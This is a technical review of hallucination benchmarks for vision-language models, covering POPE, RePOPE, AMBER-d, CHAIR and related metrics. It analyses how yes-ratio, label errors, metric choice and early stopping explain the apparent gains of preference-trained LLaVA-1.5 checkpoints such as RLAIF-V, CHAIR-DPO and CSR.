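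VCD doesn't always have this effect. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (2025), which used sampling, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's precision from 92.2% to 95.4% and lowered its recall from 72.6% to 67.9%. In *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026), which used greedy decoding, VCD lowered accuracy in all three settings. The direction of the shift depends on the set-up, so one paper's result can't be used to predict the yes-ratio in another.

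### Reading the answer from the wrong tokens

The yes-ratio can even change when the model's answers don't. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, found evaluation code that decides between "yes" and "no" by comparing the scores of two tokens. LLaVA-1.5's vocabulary has separate tokens for each word with and without a capital letter or a preceding space. The code compared the lower-case tokens without a space, which the model never produced in 9,000 questions.

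On the adversarial questions, comparing the wrong tokens gave a yes-ratio of 76.0% and an F1 of 76.1%. Including the tokens the model actually generates gave a yes-ratio of 45.2% and an F1 of 82.2%. The 6.1-point difference in F1 is larger than the adversarial improvement reported in five of the six papers that Jayakumar and Thilak surveyed. Those papers list baseline scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B from 73.5% to 82.1%. None of them explains how it read the answers, so it is unclear whether this mistake accounts for any of the spread, though a reported yes-ratio near 76% would have been an obvious sign of it.

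### RePOPE: the same questions with corrected labels

These rates all depend on COCO's labels being right. Neuhaus and Hein had two people re-examine the 500 images and agree on whether each object was visible, absent or ambiguous. The labeling errors they found were concentrated among objects that POPE counts as present.

| POPE questions | Wrong label (%) | Ambiguous (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Present objects (all settings) | 9.3 | 13.8 |
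| Absent objects, random | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Absent objects, popular | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Absent objects, adversarial | 2.2 | 7.3 |

POPE mislabels a scooter as a motorcycle in one image and parsley as broccoli in another. When it wrongly marks an object as absent, the object is usually easy to miss, such as a person in the background. Other questions are ambiguous, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. For RePOPE, Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous questions, then scored 17 open models on both versions. The table shows eight of them, ranked by F1 averaged over the three settings.

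| Model | Yes-ratio on POPE (%) | Rank on POPE | Rank on RePOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0 | 1 | 10 |
| Ovis2-8B | 45.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0 | 3 | 1 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.8 | 4 | 12 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 52.2 | 7 | 16 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7 | 12 | 2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.9 | 13 | 5 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2 | 14 | 4 |

Across all 17 models, the rank correlation between POPE and RePOPE is 0.00, a new calculation from the published rankings. The models' F1 scores on POPE are all between 85.7% and 90.1%, so fairly small changes can reorder them. But the changes aren't random. All eight models with a yes-ratio of at least 49% dropped in the ranking, and eight of the nine with a lower yes-ratio rose. (The exception, Ovis2-8B, went from second to third.)

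When POPE wrongly lists an object as present, a model that correctly answers "no" is marked wrong, and one that answers "yes" is marked right. About 140 of the 1,500 present-object questions have this problem, and about 207 more are ambiguous. Some of RLAIF-V's 194 additional "misses" in the retest may therefore have been correct answers. Neuhaus and Hein didn't test LLaVA-1.5 or the models trained from it, so how many were correct is unknown.

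The wrong labels also make false claims look rarer than they are. Correcting them nearly doubled the count of false "yes" answers for most models in the random setting. Ovis2-4B's count, for example, rose from 24 to 49.

### Which POPE figures to report together

A paper that uses POPE should report accuracy, precision, recall and yes-ratio for each setting, because none of them is enough alone. A model that confirms one present object and denies everything else has a precision of 100%. A yes-ratio of 50% doesn't guarantee good answers either. In the control by Yin and colleagues that turned close calls into "yes", the yes-ratio in the adversarial setting reached 50.1% without any gain in accuracy.

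F1, which Li and colleagues chose as POPE's main metric, is a poor substitute because it treats caution more harshly than accuracy does. In terms of the two rates,

$$F1 = \frac{2t}{1+t+f}$$

In the retest, RLAIF-V's F1 is 78.3%, 5.7 points below the base model's 84.1%, while its accuracy is 3.4 points lower.

On a balanced test, accuracy and yes-ratio are enough to calculate the other two figures, but reporting all four makes scoring mistakes easier to spot. When training or decoding changes the yes-ratio by more than a point or two, the most useful addition is the base model's accuracy when its yes-ratio is shifted to match, as in Lee's experiment. This takes almost no extra computation, because the base model has already answered every question.

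## Objects, attributes and relations: AMBER's yes/no questions compared with POPE

POPE and AMBER-d both consist of yes/no questions, but they give opposite results for RLAIF-V 7B. Yu and colleagues found that its training raised AMBER-d accuracy from 73.5% to 76.8%, while Yang and colleagues found in their retest that it lowered POPE accuracy from 84.9% to 81.6%. POVID gained 9.4 points on AMBER-d in Yu and colleagues' results and nothing on POPE in the retest.

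Answer format can't explain the results for either RLAIF-V or POVID. RLAIF-V's gain depends on AMBER-d having about twice as many questions whose answer is "no" as questions whose answer is "yes". Two other teams tested POVID and did not reproduce its gain.

### What AMBER-d asks

| Type | Questions | Right answer is "no" | What a question asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 4,924 | 100% | whether an object is in the image |
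| Attribute | 7,628 | about 50% | whether an object has a given state, number or action |
| Relation | 1,664 | about 41% | whether two objects are in direct contact |
| All | 14,216 | about 66% | |

Wang and colleagues built the existence questions from objects that are absent from the image but that annotators thought a model was likely to hallucinate. AMBER-d therefore has no existence questions about objects that are present. Half of POPE's questions are about objects that are present, and those are the questions on which RLAIF-V lost accuracy.

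The shares of attribute and relation questions whose correct answer is "no" are new calculations from the accuracy, precision and recall that Wang and colleagues published. For example, for every 100 attribute questions whose correct answer is "no", LLaVA-1.5 gets 49 wrong. Its precision of 88% means that it also wrongly answers "no" to about 7 other attribute questions, which makes about 56 errors in total. Because it gets 28% of all attribute questions wrong, 56 errors correspond to about 200 questions, so the correct answer is "no" for about half of them.

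A program that always answered "no" would get 66% accuracy on AMBER-d. Its F1 would be about 80%, because AMBER-d treats "no" as the positive class. That F1 is higher than those of six of the nine models in the original AMBER results, including LLaVA-1.5 at 74.7%. Wang and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and calculated accuracy over all questions so that models couldn't score well just by rejecting everything. But because two thirds of the correct answers are "no", accuracy also favours models that tend to answer "no".

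An experiment by Yan and colleagues shows how much a model's tendency to answer "no" can affect its accuracy. They reworded AMBER-d's questions in negative form, which reversed the right answers. Qwen-VL-7B answered "yes" about as often as before (22.0% of questions, compared with 19.3%), but its accuracy fell from 76.1% to 44.0%. Negative questions are also confusing, so the balance of yes and no answers may not account for the whole drop.

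### How RLAIF-V gained on AMBER-d

Accuracy and F1 together reveal how often a model says "no" correctly and incorrectly. Let E be the error rate (1 minus accuracy) and N the number of correct "no" answers as a share of all questions. Then

$$F1 = \frac{2N}{2N+E}, \qquad N = \frac{F1 \times E}{2(1-F1)}$$

The base model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, has an F1 of 77.7% and an error rate of 26.5%, so N, the share of all questions it correctly answers "no", is 0.777 × 0.265 ÷ 0.446, or 46.2%. "No" is the right answer to 66.3% of the questions, so the model rejects about 70% of false statements and accepts about 30%. The rest of its errors come from rejecting about 19% of true statements.

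The table shows this calculation for LLaVA-1.5-7B after training on different data, using results from the ablation experiments by Yu and colleagues. All figures are percentages, and those for Object HalBench are response-level hallucination rates.

| Training data | Object HalBench | AMBER-d accuracy | AMBER-d F1 | False statements rejected | True statements rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.5 | 73.5 | 77.7 | 70 | 19 |
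| VL-Feedback (GPT-4V's ratings) | 37.9 | 72.8 | 82.6 | 97 | 76 |
| RLHF-V (human corrections) | 28.5 | 76.4 | 84.6 | 98 | 66 |
| RLAIF-V method, OmniLMM as labeller | 33.0 | 75.2 | 78.2 | 67 | 9 |
| RLAIF-V method, LLaVA-NeXT as labeller | 20.6 | 80.5 | 86.0 | 90 | 39 |
| RLAIF-V 7B, final model | 10.5 | 76.8 | 84.5 | 95 | 60 |

On AMBER-d, the final RLAIF-V 7B wrongly answers "yes" about 2,430 fewer times than the base model but wrongly answers "no" about 1,960 more times, for a net accuracy gain of 3.3 points. If AMBER-d had equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers and each model's error rates on the two kinds of question stayed the same, the final model would be less accurate than the base model, at about 68% compared with 75%.

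If POPE had AMBER-d's balance of answers, RLAIF-V would trail its base model by only 0.2 points instead of 3.4, at the rates from the retest by Yang and colleagues. Answer balance therefore explains nearly all of the loss on POPE, though changing it would not turn the loss into a gain. The rest of the difference between the benchmarks probably arises because the base model accepts about 30% of false suggestions on AMBER-d but only 10% on POPE's adversarial questions, so extra caution can remove more errors on AMBER-d.

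All of AMBER-d's true statements concern attributes and relations, because its existence questions are all about absent objects. RLAIF-V's greater caution therefore extends to attributes and relations, and it rejects most of the true statements about what objects look like, how many there are, what they are doing and whether they touch. The calculation can't show whether the model perceives these things less well or only needs more evidence to answer yes, and nobody has published the equivalent of Lee's shifted-threshold test for AMBER-d.

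### When accuracy and F1 disagree on the same answers

After training on VL-Feedback, the model makes slightly more errors than the base model, but its F1 is 4.9 points higher. It gives fewer correct "yes" answers and more correct "no" answers, and F1 counts only correct "no" answers as true positives.

Accuracy and F1 also rank the training data differently. VL-Feedback scores higher than RLAIF-V's method with OmniLMM as the labeller on F1 (82.6% against 78.2%) but lower on accuracy (72.8% against 75.2%), and it also does worse on Object HalBench. The OmniLMM version has the best balance of any model in the table, rejecting only 9% of true statements, yet its F1 is barely above the base model's.

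*Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case. Adding 6,000 of the paper's own preference pairs to HA-DPO's training data raised F1 from 78.0% to 84.2% but accuracy only from 74.2% to 76.6%. By the same calculation, the share of true statements the model rejected rose from about 16% to 58%. Training on the paper's full dataset without HA-DPO's data gave a lower F1, 79.3%, but almost the same accuracy, 76.1%, and that model rejected about 10% of true statements.

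F1 on AMBER-d ignores correct "yes" answers, which makes it behave more like a hallucination rate. This may be why it agreed better than accuracy with the human labels in the RLAIF-V results. That agreement is a poor reason to prefer F1 as a measure of grounding, because a model can raise its F1 without using the image.

Accuracy and F1 are easier to interpret for stronger models. *SAVAA* (2026) reports 89.1% accuracy and 91.7% F1 for Qwen3-VL-8B, with precision and recall both near 92%. A program that always answers "no" scores far lower on both accuracy and F1.

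### POVID's gain in two later tests

A greater tendency to answer "no" can't explain all of POVID's 9.4-point gain. By the calculation above, POVID rejected 89% of false statements, against 70% for the base model, and 30% of true ones, against 19%. If "yes" and "no" had been the correct answer equally often, it would still have gained about 4 points.

But the gain disappeared in later tests. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested POVID's public weights in *Token Preference Optimization with Self-Calibrated Visual-Anchored Rewards for Hallucination Mitigation* and found 71.9% accuracy, compared with 71.7% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* reports 78.4% for POVID and 78.8% for the base model. F1 changed by less than half a point in both tests.

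The gain in the first test most likely came from the checkpoint or the settings used. POVID's training probably did not improve its yes/no answers, which is consistent with its flat result on POPE.

This one score also accounts for much of AMBER-d's apparent disagreement with other tests. If POVID's accuracy in the RLAIF-V results were the same as the base model's, the rank correlation between AMBER-d accuracy and the human labels would rise from 0.07 to 0.38, and the correlation with Object HalBench would rise from 0.02 to 0.40. Both would still be weak, but the rankings would no longer look unrelated.

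The base model's own accuracy ranges from 71.5% to 78.8% across these papers, a wider spread than most of the gains from training.

### Different types of error in one answer format

The balance of yes and no answers in AMBER-d makes it hard to tell whether models really rank differently on objects and attributes. HQH, a benchmark by Yan and colleagues, avoids this problem by asking for free-form answers to all its questions, 500 in each of eight categories. A language model compares the main part of each answer with a reference answer, and its verdicts agreed closely with human ratings.

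The table shows the percentage of main answers that each of the two models got wrong. Object questions cover existence and counting, attribute questions cover colour and action, and scene questions cover spatial relations, comparisons, surroundings and text in the image.

| Model | Objects | Attributes | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emu2-Chat | 34.9 | 35.6 | 59.4 |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 52.6 | 30.6 | 38.6 |

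Emu2-Chat is far better than Qwen-VL-7B on objects, but somewhat worse on attributes and far worse on scenes. The answer format and the judge are the same throughout, so the type of question must cause the reversal. Neither model was trained on AI feedback to reduce hallucination, so the comparison shows only that rankings can change with the type of error.

The pair is also an extreme case. Error type, like answer format, affects rankings most when models have similar error rates. Across all 30 entries in the HQH results, the rankings on objects and on scenes have a correlation of 0.84, but among the 12 entries with object error rates between 47% and 54%, the correlation is −0.17.

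### Feedback-trained models by question type

*Aligning with Your Own Voice* is the most useful source on whether this happens after training on AI feedback, because it reports AMBER-d accuracy by question type for several public checkpoints. It also introduces AVES-DPO, a method in which two object detectors check the objects in a model's description and two versions of Qwen3-VL check the attributes and relations. A verdict counts only when both checkers agree. The model then corrects its own description and adds missing details, and the corrected version becomes the preferred answer.

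Peng and colleagues' method, SENTINEL, also uses two object detectors but checks only objects. It samples several possible next sentences for a description and marks one without a hallucinated object as preferred. The table shows the percentage accuracy of models trained from LLaVA-1.5-7B, with LLaVA-RLHF (human feedback) and POVID (rule-based pairs) for comparison.

| Model | Existence | Attribute | Relation | All |
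|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVES-DPO | 90.6 | 80.4 | 66.6 | 82.3 |
| SENTINEL | 91.4 | 80.0 | 48.7 | 80.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 87.4 | 77.7 | 58.5 | 78.8 |
| POVID | 87.8 | 77.3 | 55.5 | 78.4 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 67.4 | 73.2 | 64.7 | 70.2 |

SENTINEL ranks first on existence and last on relations. Across the five models, the ranking by existence accuracy has a correlation of 0.8 with the ranking by attribute accuracy and −0.4 with the ranking by relation accuracy. Among the four 13-billion-parameter models in the same paper, the correlation between the existence and relation rankings is −0.8. LLaVA-RLHF ranks first of those four on existence and last on relations, and AVES-DPO is the reverse.

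A tendency to answer "no" could produce part of this pattern, since "no" is always right for existence questions but right for only 41% of relation questions. SENTINEL and AVES-DPO score within a point of each other on existence and attributes, but AVES-DPO scores 18 points higher on relations. A tendency to answer "no" can't easily explain that gap, because the two models' overall accuracy and F1 imply that both reject about 30% of true statements. A plausible reason is that AVES-DPO's training data includes corrected relations, while SENTINEL's labels come from object detectors.

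Overall accuracy does not show SENTINEL's loss on relation questions because they make up only 12% of AMBER-d. The 9.8-point fall on these questions lowers overall accuracy by 1.1 points, which the 4-point rise on existence questions more than offsets. Even the base model's relation score is weak, since always answering "yes" to these questions would get 59%.

Peng and colleagues' own results contradict this account of SENTINEL. It raises the base model's F1 on all three question types: from 82.4% to 88.7% on existence, 64.0% to 67.6% on attributes and 67.7% to 70.6% on relations. The three models in their results that had further training rank in the same order on every type, with SENTINEL first and HA-DPO second.

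The choice of metric can't fully explain the difference between the two papers' results. With 48.7% accuracy on relation questions, the highest possible F1 is about 62%, well below the 70.6% that Peng and colleagues report. The two teams must have obtained different answers, perhaps because they used different prompts or versions of the model.

*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) gives a second example of the trade-off. Its method trains LLaVA-1.5-7B on preference pairs in three stages, from easy to hard. After the easy stage, the existence score rose from 94.3% to 97.6% and the relation score fell from 69.1% to 59.9%, while the overall score barely changed, from 85.2% to 85.6%. These appear to be F1 scores, because accuracies for the three types would average to a lower overall figure. If so, the relation score fell close to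 the roughly 58% that a program would get by always answering "no".

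## Lower hallucination or fewer objects named: four models compared at equal recall

In the retest by Yang and colleagues, the models that hallucinated least on AMBER-g also tended to name fewer of the objects present. The hallucination rate alone doesn't show whether a model recognises objects better or just mentions fewer. *HallE-Control* (2023) raised this problem early. In that paper's tests, InstructBLIP had a very low hallucination rate but named only 0.8 objects per sentence, which made comparing it with wordier models almost meaningless.

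Lee measured how much of the improvement from preference training could be matched by LLaVA-1.5-7B just by ending its responses sooner. The comparison used the same four checkpoints as the POPE test: RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO, CSR and HA-DPO.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* describes CHAIR-DPO, which gets its preferences from the CHAIR metric. LLaVA-1.5-7B writes two answers to a prompt, an object detector lists the COCO objects in the image, and the answer with the lower CHAIRi is preferred. Discarding ties removes almost 90% of the pairs and leaves about 70,000. Because CHAIRi ignores omissions, this rule can favour answers that name fewer objects.

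In the same paper, lowering β, which lets the trained model drift further from the base model, cut the share of AMBER-g descriptions with a hallucination from 18.4% to 14.7%, but it also cut Cover from 48.7% to 46.6%. The base model hallucinated in 35.0% of descriptions and had a Cover of 51.7%. A rival method called REVERSE had the lowest hallucination rate (10.2%) of the LLaVA-1.5-7B variants compared, and by far the lowest Cover (26.9%).

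*Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* (2024) describes CSR, which builds several candidate answers sentence by sentence and pairs the one it rates highest with the one it rates lowest.

### Hallucination, recall and F1

Lee asked each model to describe 500 COCO images and AMBER's 1,004 images in detail, with greedy decoding. All figures in the table are percentages except the word counts. The first five columns of scores are for COCO.

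| Model | CHAIRi | Distinct objects that are wrong | Recall | F1 | Words | AMBER CHAIR | AMBER Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.4 | 26.4 | 80.5 | 76.9 | 90 | 7.5 | 51.8 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4 | 7.4 | 68.4 | 78.7 | 93 | 3.0 | 50.0 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9 | 7.3 | 65.1 | 76.5 | 78 | 3.1 | 46.6 |
| CSR | 5.5 | 11.4 | 66.0 | 75.7 | 75 | 4.4 | 45.1 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1 | 21.5 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 84 | 6.6 | 49.8 |

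CHAIRi counts every mention, so a description that mentions a real dog five times and an absent bench once has a CHAIRi of 17%. Counting each object type once gives 50%. The choice matters because more than half of the object mentions in these descriptions repeat a type already named. The F1 in the table counts each object type once for both precision and recall.

All four trained models hallucinate less than the base model and have lower recall. RLAIF-V's CHAIRi is 11 points lower and its recall is 12 points lower. F1 rises by 1.8 points for RLAIF-V (95% interval −0.01 to 4.0) and 0.4 for HA-DPO, and falls by 0.4 for CHAIR-DPO and 1.2 for CSR, but none of these changes is statistically significant. On a held-out set of 500 other COCO images, the only significant change is for CSR, whose F1 falls by 2.0 points (interval 0.2 to 3.9).

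The five models' rankings by CHAIRi and F1 correlate at only 0.2, although the F1 scores are too close together for their order to mean much. CHAIR-DPO and CSR score much better than the base model on CHAIRi and slightly worse on F1.

A short calculation explains why such a large drop in hallucination leaves F1 almost unchanged. Let T be the number of real objects a description names, N the number of objects it names in total and G the number of objects in the image. Then

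$$F1 = \frac{2T}{N+G}$$

Losing one real object lowers the numerator of F1 by 2 and the denominator by 1. Removing k false objects lowers only the denominator, by k. The two effects cancel when 2 = F1 × (1 + k), which gives k = 1.6 at the base model's F1 of 0.77. A model therefore has to remove at least 1.6 false objects for each real one it loses to keep its F1 from falling.

Based on the published averages, RLAIF-V names about 0.69 fewer false object types per description than the base model and 0.36 fewer real ones, a ratio of 1.9. The ratio is about 1.7 for HA-DPO, 1.5 for CHAIR-DPO and 1.4 for CSR. RLAIF-V and HA-DPO, with ratios above 1.6, gained F1, while CHAIR-DPO and CSR, with ratios below it, lost F1.

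But 1.6 isn't the right exchange rate for every user, and comparing models at the same recall avoids having to choose one.

### Making the base model stop earlier

At each step, a language model scores every possible next token, including a special one that ends the text. Lee used this to move the base model to any lower recall:

1. Add a constant to the score of the end-of-text token at every step. The larger the constant, the sooner the model stops and the fewer objects it names.
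2. Record recall and CHAIRi for many values of the constant. Together they form a curve of hallucination against recall.
3. Find the constant at which the base model's recall equals the trained model's.
4. Compare the two hallucination rates there. Any remaining advantage of the trained model is something that early stopping can't reproduce.

As in the POPE test, the study chose the constant on half of the images and compared the models on the other half, this time over five random splits.

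The whole curve requires only one run of the base model. Under greedy decoding, the constant added to the end-of-text token's score has no effect until that token scores highest, so the new description is the old one cut short. Suppose the end-of-text token scores 2.5 below the best alternative after the third sentence, 1 below it after the fourth, and more than 2.5 below it at every other point before the fourth sentence ends. A constant of 2 then ends the text after the fourth sentence, and a constant of 3 ends it after the third or earlier.

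Stopping early lowers the hallucination rate because false objects tend to come late in a description, but it also removes some real objects. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, argue that false objects appear when a model runs out of things it can recognise and keeps writing, not because of length itself. When they cropped images to about a third of their area, or put two sentences of description in the prompt and asked for other details, the false objects appeared earlier.

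The stopping share is the fraction of a trained model's improvement that the base model reproduces in this way:

$$s = 1 - \frac{\text{gain left at equal recall}}{\text{raw gain}}$$

RLAIF-V lowers CHAIRi from the base model's 14.39% to 3.39%, a raw gain of 11.00 points. When the base model stops early enough to match RLAIF-V's recall, its CHAIRi is about 7.65%, which reduces the gain to 4.26 points. The share of the raw gain that disappears at equal recall is therefore s = 1 − 4.26 ÷ 11.00, or 61%.

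### How much of the gain stopping reproduces

The table gives the results for three of the models, with 95% intervals in parentheses where the study reports them. Gains are in percentage points, for CHAIRi on COCO and for AMBER's version of CHAIR.

| Model | Images | Raw gain | Gain left at equal recall | Stopping share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | COCO, first set | 11.00 | 4.26 (2.62 to 6.08) | 61 (48 to 74) |
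| RLAIF-V | COCO, held-out set | 11.86 | 4.99 (3.53 to 6.43) | 58 |
| RLAIF-V | AMBER | 4.46 | 3.58 (2.57 to 4.57) | 20 (6 to 37) |
| CHAIR-DPO | COCO, first set | 10.49 | 2.39 (0.97 to 4.13) | 77 (63 to 90) |
| CHAIR-DPO | COCO, held-out set | 11.84 | 4.61 (3.10 to 6.11) | 61 |
| CHAIR-DPO | AMBER | 4.39 | 1.56 (0.92 to 2.30) | 64 (50 to 77) |
| CSR | COCO, first set | 8.90 | 1.28 (−0.03 to 2.75) | 86 (72 to 100) |
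| CSR | COCO, held-out set | 9.62 | 2.46 (1.10 to 3.58) | 74 |
| CSR | AMBER | 3.09 | −0.10 (−0.70 to 0.55) | 103 (84 to 127) |

On COCO images, stopping the base model early reproduces more than half of the gain for all three models other than HA-DPO. On AMBER, it reproduces all of CSR's gain but only a fifth of RLAIF-V's, mostly because RLAIF-V's Cover is 1.8 points below the base model's, so the base model barely has to stop early to match it. HA-DPO's raw gain is too small to calculate a meaningful share. Its gain at equal recall is −1.49 points on the first COCO set, 1.09 on the held-out set and −0.14 on AMBER, and all three intervals include zero.

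Matching recall keeps the four trained models in the same order but changes the gaps between them. Before matching, RLAIF-V and CHAIR-DPO have almost the same CHAIRi on the first COCO set. At equal recall, RLAIF-V leads by 1.9 points there and by 2.0 points on AMBER, both significant differences. On the held-out set, the lead is only 0.4 points, so the evidence that RLAIF-V is better than CHAIR-DPO is weaker than the first set suggests.

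Lee presents the stopping share as a measure of what a simple alternative can achieve and makes no claim about what training changed inside the model. A high share doesn't mean that training taught a model to stop early. RLAIF-V, for example, writes 93 words on average, while the base model reaches the same recall in 52.

CSR's small remaining gain on COCO also looks doubtful. At equal recall on the first set, CSR makes about 0.34 false mentions per description, compared with about 0.29 for the stopped base model. CSR still has the lower CHAIRi because it makes more object mentions per description (6.2 against 4.3), and the additional mentions are mostly repeats of real objects. CSR is slightly worse on CHAIRs, the share of descriptions with any false object (21.0% against 20.0%). RLAIF-V is much better than the stopped base model on the same measure (14.8% against 22.4%).

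The base model can also do better than the stopping curve. When prompted for a brief description, it had a CHAIRi of 11.5% at 79.0% recall, compared with 13.2% on the stopping curve at the same recall. That difference could be due to chance, but a similar one on AMBER was significant. The base model with a better prompt might therefore reproduce more of the gain than these shares indicate.

### Why equal length is a weaker comparison

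Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already compared models at equal description length in *Toward a Stable, Fair, and Comprehensive Evaluation of Object Hallucination*. They had twelve models describe 256 COCO images using 25 different prompts. For each model, they plotted CHAIRi against the average description length for each prompt, and the points lay close to a straight line, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.99. Their method, LeHaCE, fits that line and uses it to estimate the hallucination rate at a chosen length. The line's slope is a second metric, which measures how quickly hallucination increases as descriptions get longer.

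Length changes the ranking a lot. InstructBLIP has the lowest CHAIRi at 20 words (2.4%) but ranks sixth at 80 words (10.6%), while LLaVA moves from eleventh to fifth. Across the twelve models, the correlation between the rankings at 20 and 80 words is 0.37, calculated for this report from the published scores.

LeHaCE works well when models name objects at a similar rate per word. Preference training seems to change that rate. RLAIF-V writes slightly more than its base model but names 2.2 types of object per description, compared with the base model's 3.2. A comparison at equal length would leave the base model's descriptions unchanged, so it would attribute none of RLAIF-V's gain to naming fewer objects. When Lee used the end-of-text constant to match word counts instead of recall, early stopping reproduced 0% of RLAIF-V's gain on COCO, 14% of CHAIR-DPO's, 22% of CSR's and 24% of HA-DPO's.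 This isn't a full test of LeHaCE, which needs several prompts to fit its line.

Dividing by length has the same weakness. *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports false object mentions per 100 tokens to check that a method's improvement doesn't come only from slightly shorter descriptions. This check is reasonable for that purpose, but a model can also improve its score by adding sentences that name no new objects. CSR makes about 0.45 false mentions per 100 words and the stopped base model 0.59, although CSR makes more per description.

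### Objects that longer descriptions don't bring back

If the trained models lost recall only because they stopped too soon, making them write more should restore it. To discourage stopping, Lee subtracted up to 10 from the end-of-text score and looked at the setting that produced the longest descriptions while fewer than 5% of them reached the 512-token limit.

| Model | Words | Types of object named | Lost recall recovered, COCO | Lost Cover recovered, AMBER |
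|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 93 → 98 | 2.16 → 2.17 | 2% | 17% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 78 → 117 | 2.06 → 2.13 | 9% | 24% |
| CSR | 75 → 90 | 2.17 → 2.21 | 4% | 8% |

On COCO, 94% to 96% of the added object mentions repeated an object type the description had already named. For example, RLAIF-V added a closing sentence about a bride and groom enjoying their cake to a description that had already mentioned the people and the cake.

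CHAIR-DPO gives the clearest result because it wrote 39 more words per description but named almost no new objects. RLAIF-V added only five words, so its result is weak evidence of what a much longer description would contain.

HA-DPO recovered more, 58% of its lost recall on COCO. Pushing it further, to the base model's recall, made 61% of its descriptions hit the length limit and caused heavy repetition. Its CHAIRi was then 1.7 points better than the base model's, but repeating real objects can lower CHAIRi without removing any false ones. The share of distinct objects that were wrong was 1.2 points higher than the base model's, a difference within the margin of error.

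The base model names about half of the real COCO objects that RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR leave out of their descriptions. Lee therefore tried adding objects back by appending a sentence such as "There is also a handbag in the image" when only the base model had named the object and had given the word a high enough probability.

On the held-out set, this brought all three models within one point of the base model's recall. The share of distinct objects that were wrong rose from 8.4% to 21.6% for RLAIF-V, still below the base model's 26.9%. CHAIR-DPO and CSR ended at 25.0% and 25.8%, which is no clear improvement over a base model that stopped slightly early. More than half of the appended objects weren't in the image, so restoring recall also removed most of the original gain.

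### The same trade-off in decoding methods

Methods that change only how a model selects words show a similar pattern. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested six of them on LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-NeXT, each with about seven billion parameters. Versions of LLaVA-NeXT that hallucinated less also tended to name fewer real objects. They report a Pearson correlation of 0.73 between CHAIRs and recall on COCO, and 0.70 between the hallucination rate and Cover on AMBER.

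The same calculation from their published scores gives 0.90 and 0.77 for LLaVA-1.5, and 0.79 and 0.20 for InstructBLIP. Each coefficient is calculated from seven points (the unmodified model and the six methods), so the 95% interval around 0.73 runs from just below 0 to 0.96. The consistent results on COCO across three models are better evidence than any single coefficient.

CEI, which alters the model's internal activations as it generates text, is a typical case. On LLaVA-1.5, it lowered CHAIRs from 46.6% to 31.0% and recall from 79.6% to 68.6%. Visual contrastive decoding increased hallucination on LLaVA-1.5 and slightly increased recall. CAAC and AFTER are exceptions. On LLaVA-NeXT, CAAC lowered CHAIRs from 33.0% to 30.0% and left recall unchanged. On LLaVA-1.5, AFTER lowered the AMBER hallucination rate by one point and raised Cover by almost three.

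AFTER's results are further evidence against using description length as a control. On LLaVA-NeXT, it produced the longest descriptions, at 216 tokens compared with 173 for the unmodified model. It also had the lowest CHAIRs, 25.8%, and its recall was 1.8 points below the unmodified model's.

Fazli and colleagues call this pattern risk suppression, meaning that a model makes fewer false claims because it makes fewer claims overall. To check whether the methods improved perception more generally, they used MMStar, a multiple-choice test designed so that models can't answer from the text alone. In fine-grained perception, only two of the 18 combinations of model and method gained more than one point. But Fazli and colleagues don't measure grounding directly, and their correlations don't show why a given method behaves as it does. They also didn't test any model with preference training, but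 Lee ran MMStar on the four trained checkpoints and found no significant change for any of them. This result is consistent with the idea that the training made descriptions more cautious without improving vision much.

### The gain that remains, and the value of caution

Part of the gain remains at equal recall. The evidence is strongest for RLAIF-V, which keeps 3.6 to 5.0 points on all three image sets. Lee also found direct evidence that the image has more influence on which objects RLAIF-V names after training. Lee gave each model the base model's descriptions and measured how training had changed the probability of each object word. In RLAIF-V, training made the false objects about 1,000 times less likely on average and the real ones about 15 times less likely. Most of this difference disappeared when the prompt contained the wrong image.

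The same numbers help explain the lost recall, since even real objects became much less likely to be named. They also fit RLAIF-V's higher threshold for answering "yes" on POPE.

CHAIR-DPO made false objects less likely than real ones by a much smaller margin, and the margin was the same whichever image was in the prompt. This suggests that it learned which objects the base model often invents, regardless of the image. That could let a model beat the stopping curve without using the image any better, so a gain at equal recall isn't proof of better grounding. CSR and HA-DPO showed even smaller margins, which didn't grow when the prompt contained the correct image.

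Making a model more cautious can be worthwhile even if it then names fewer objects. In *Less is More*, Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B to end its descriptions at a better time. Ordinary instruction tuning lowers the probability of stopping wherever the example text continues, even if the model has already described everything it can recognise. They removed this effect and kept the part of training that teaches the model when to stop. CHAIRi fell from 15.4% to 11.3% and recall from 77.1% to 74.3%, without any preference data. Truncating the descriptions or rewarding the model for stopping gave a worse trade-off between hallucination and recall.

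Yue and colleagues call the lower recall a "beneficial compromise" because the model guesses less often. That may well be right for a reader who acts on a description without seeing the image.

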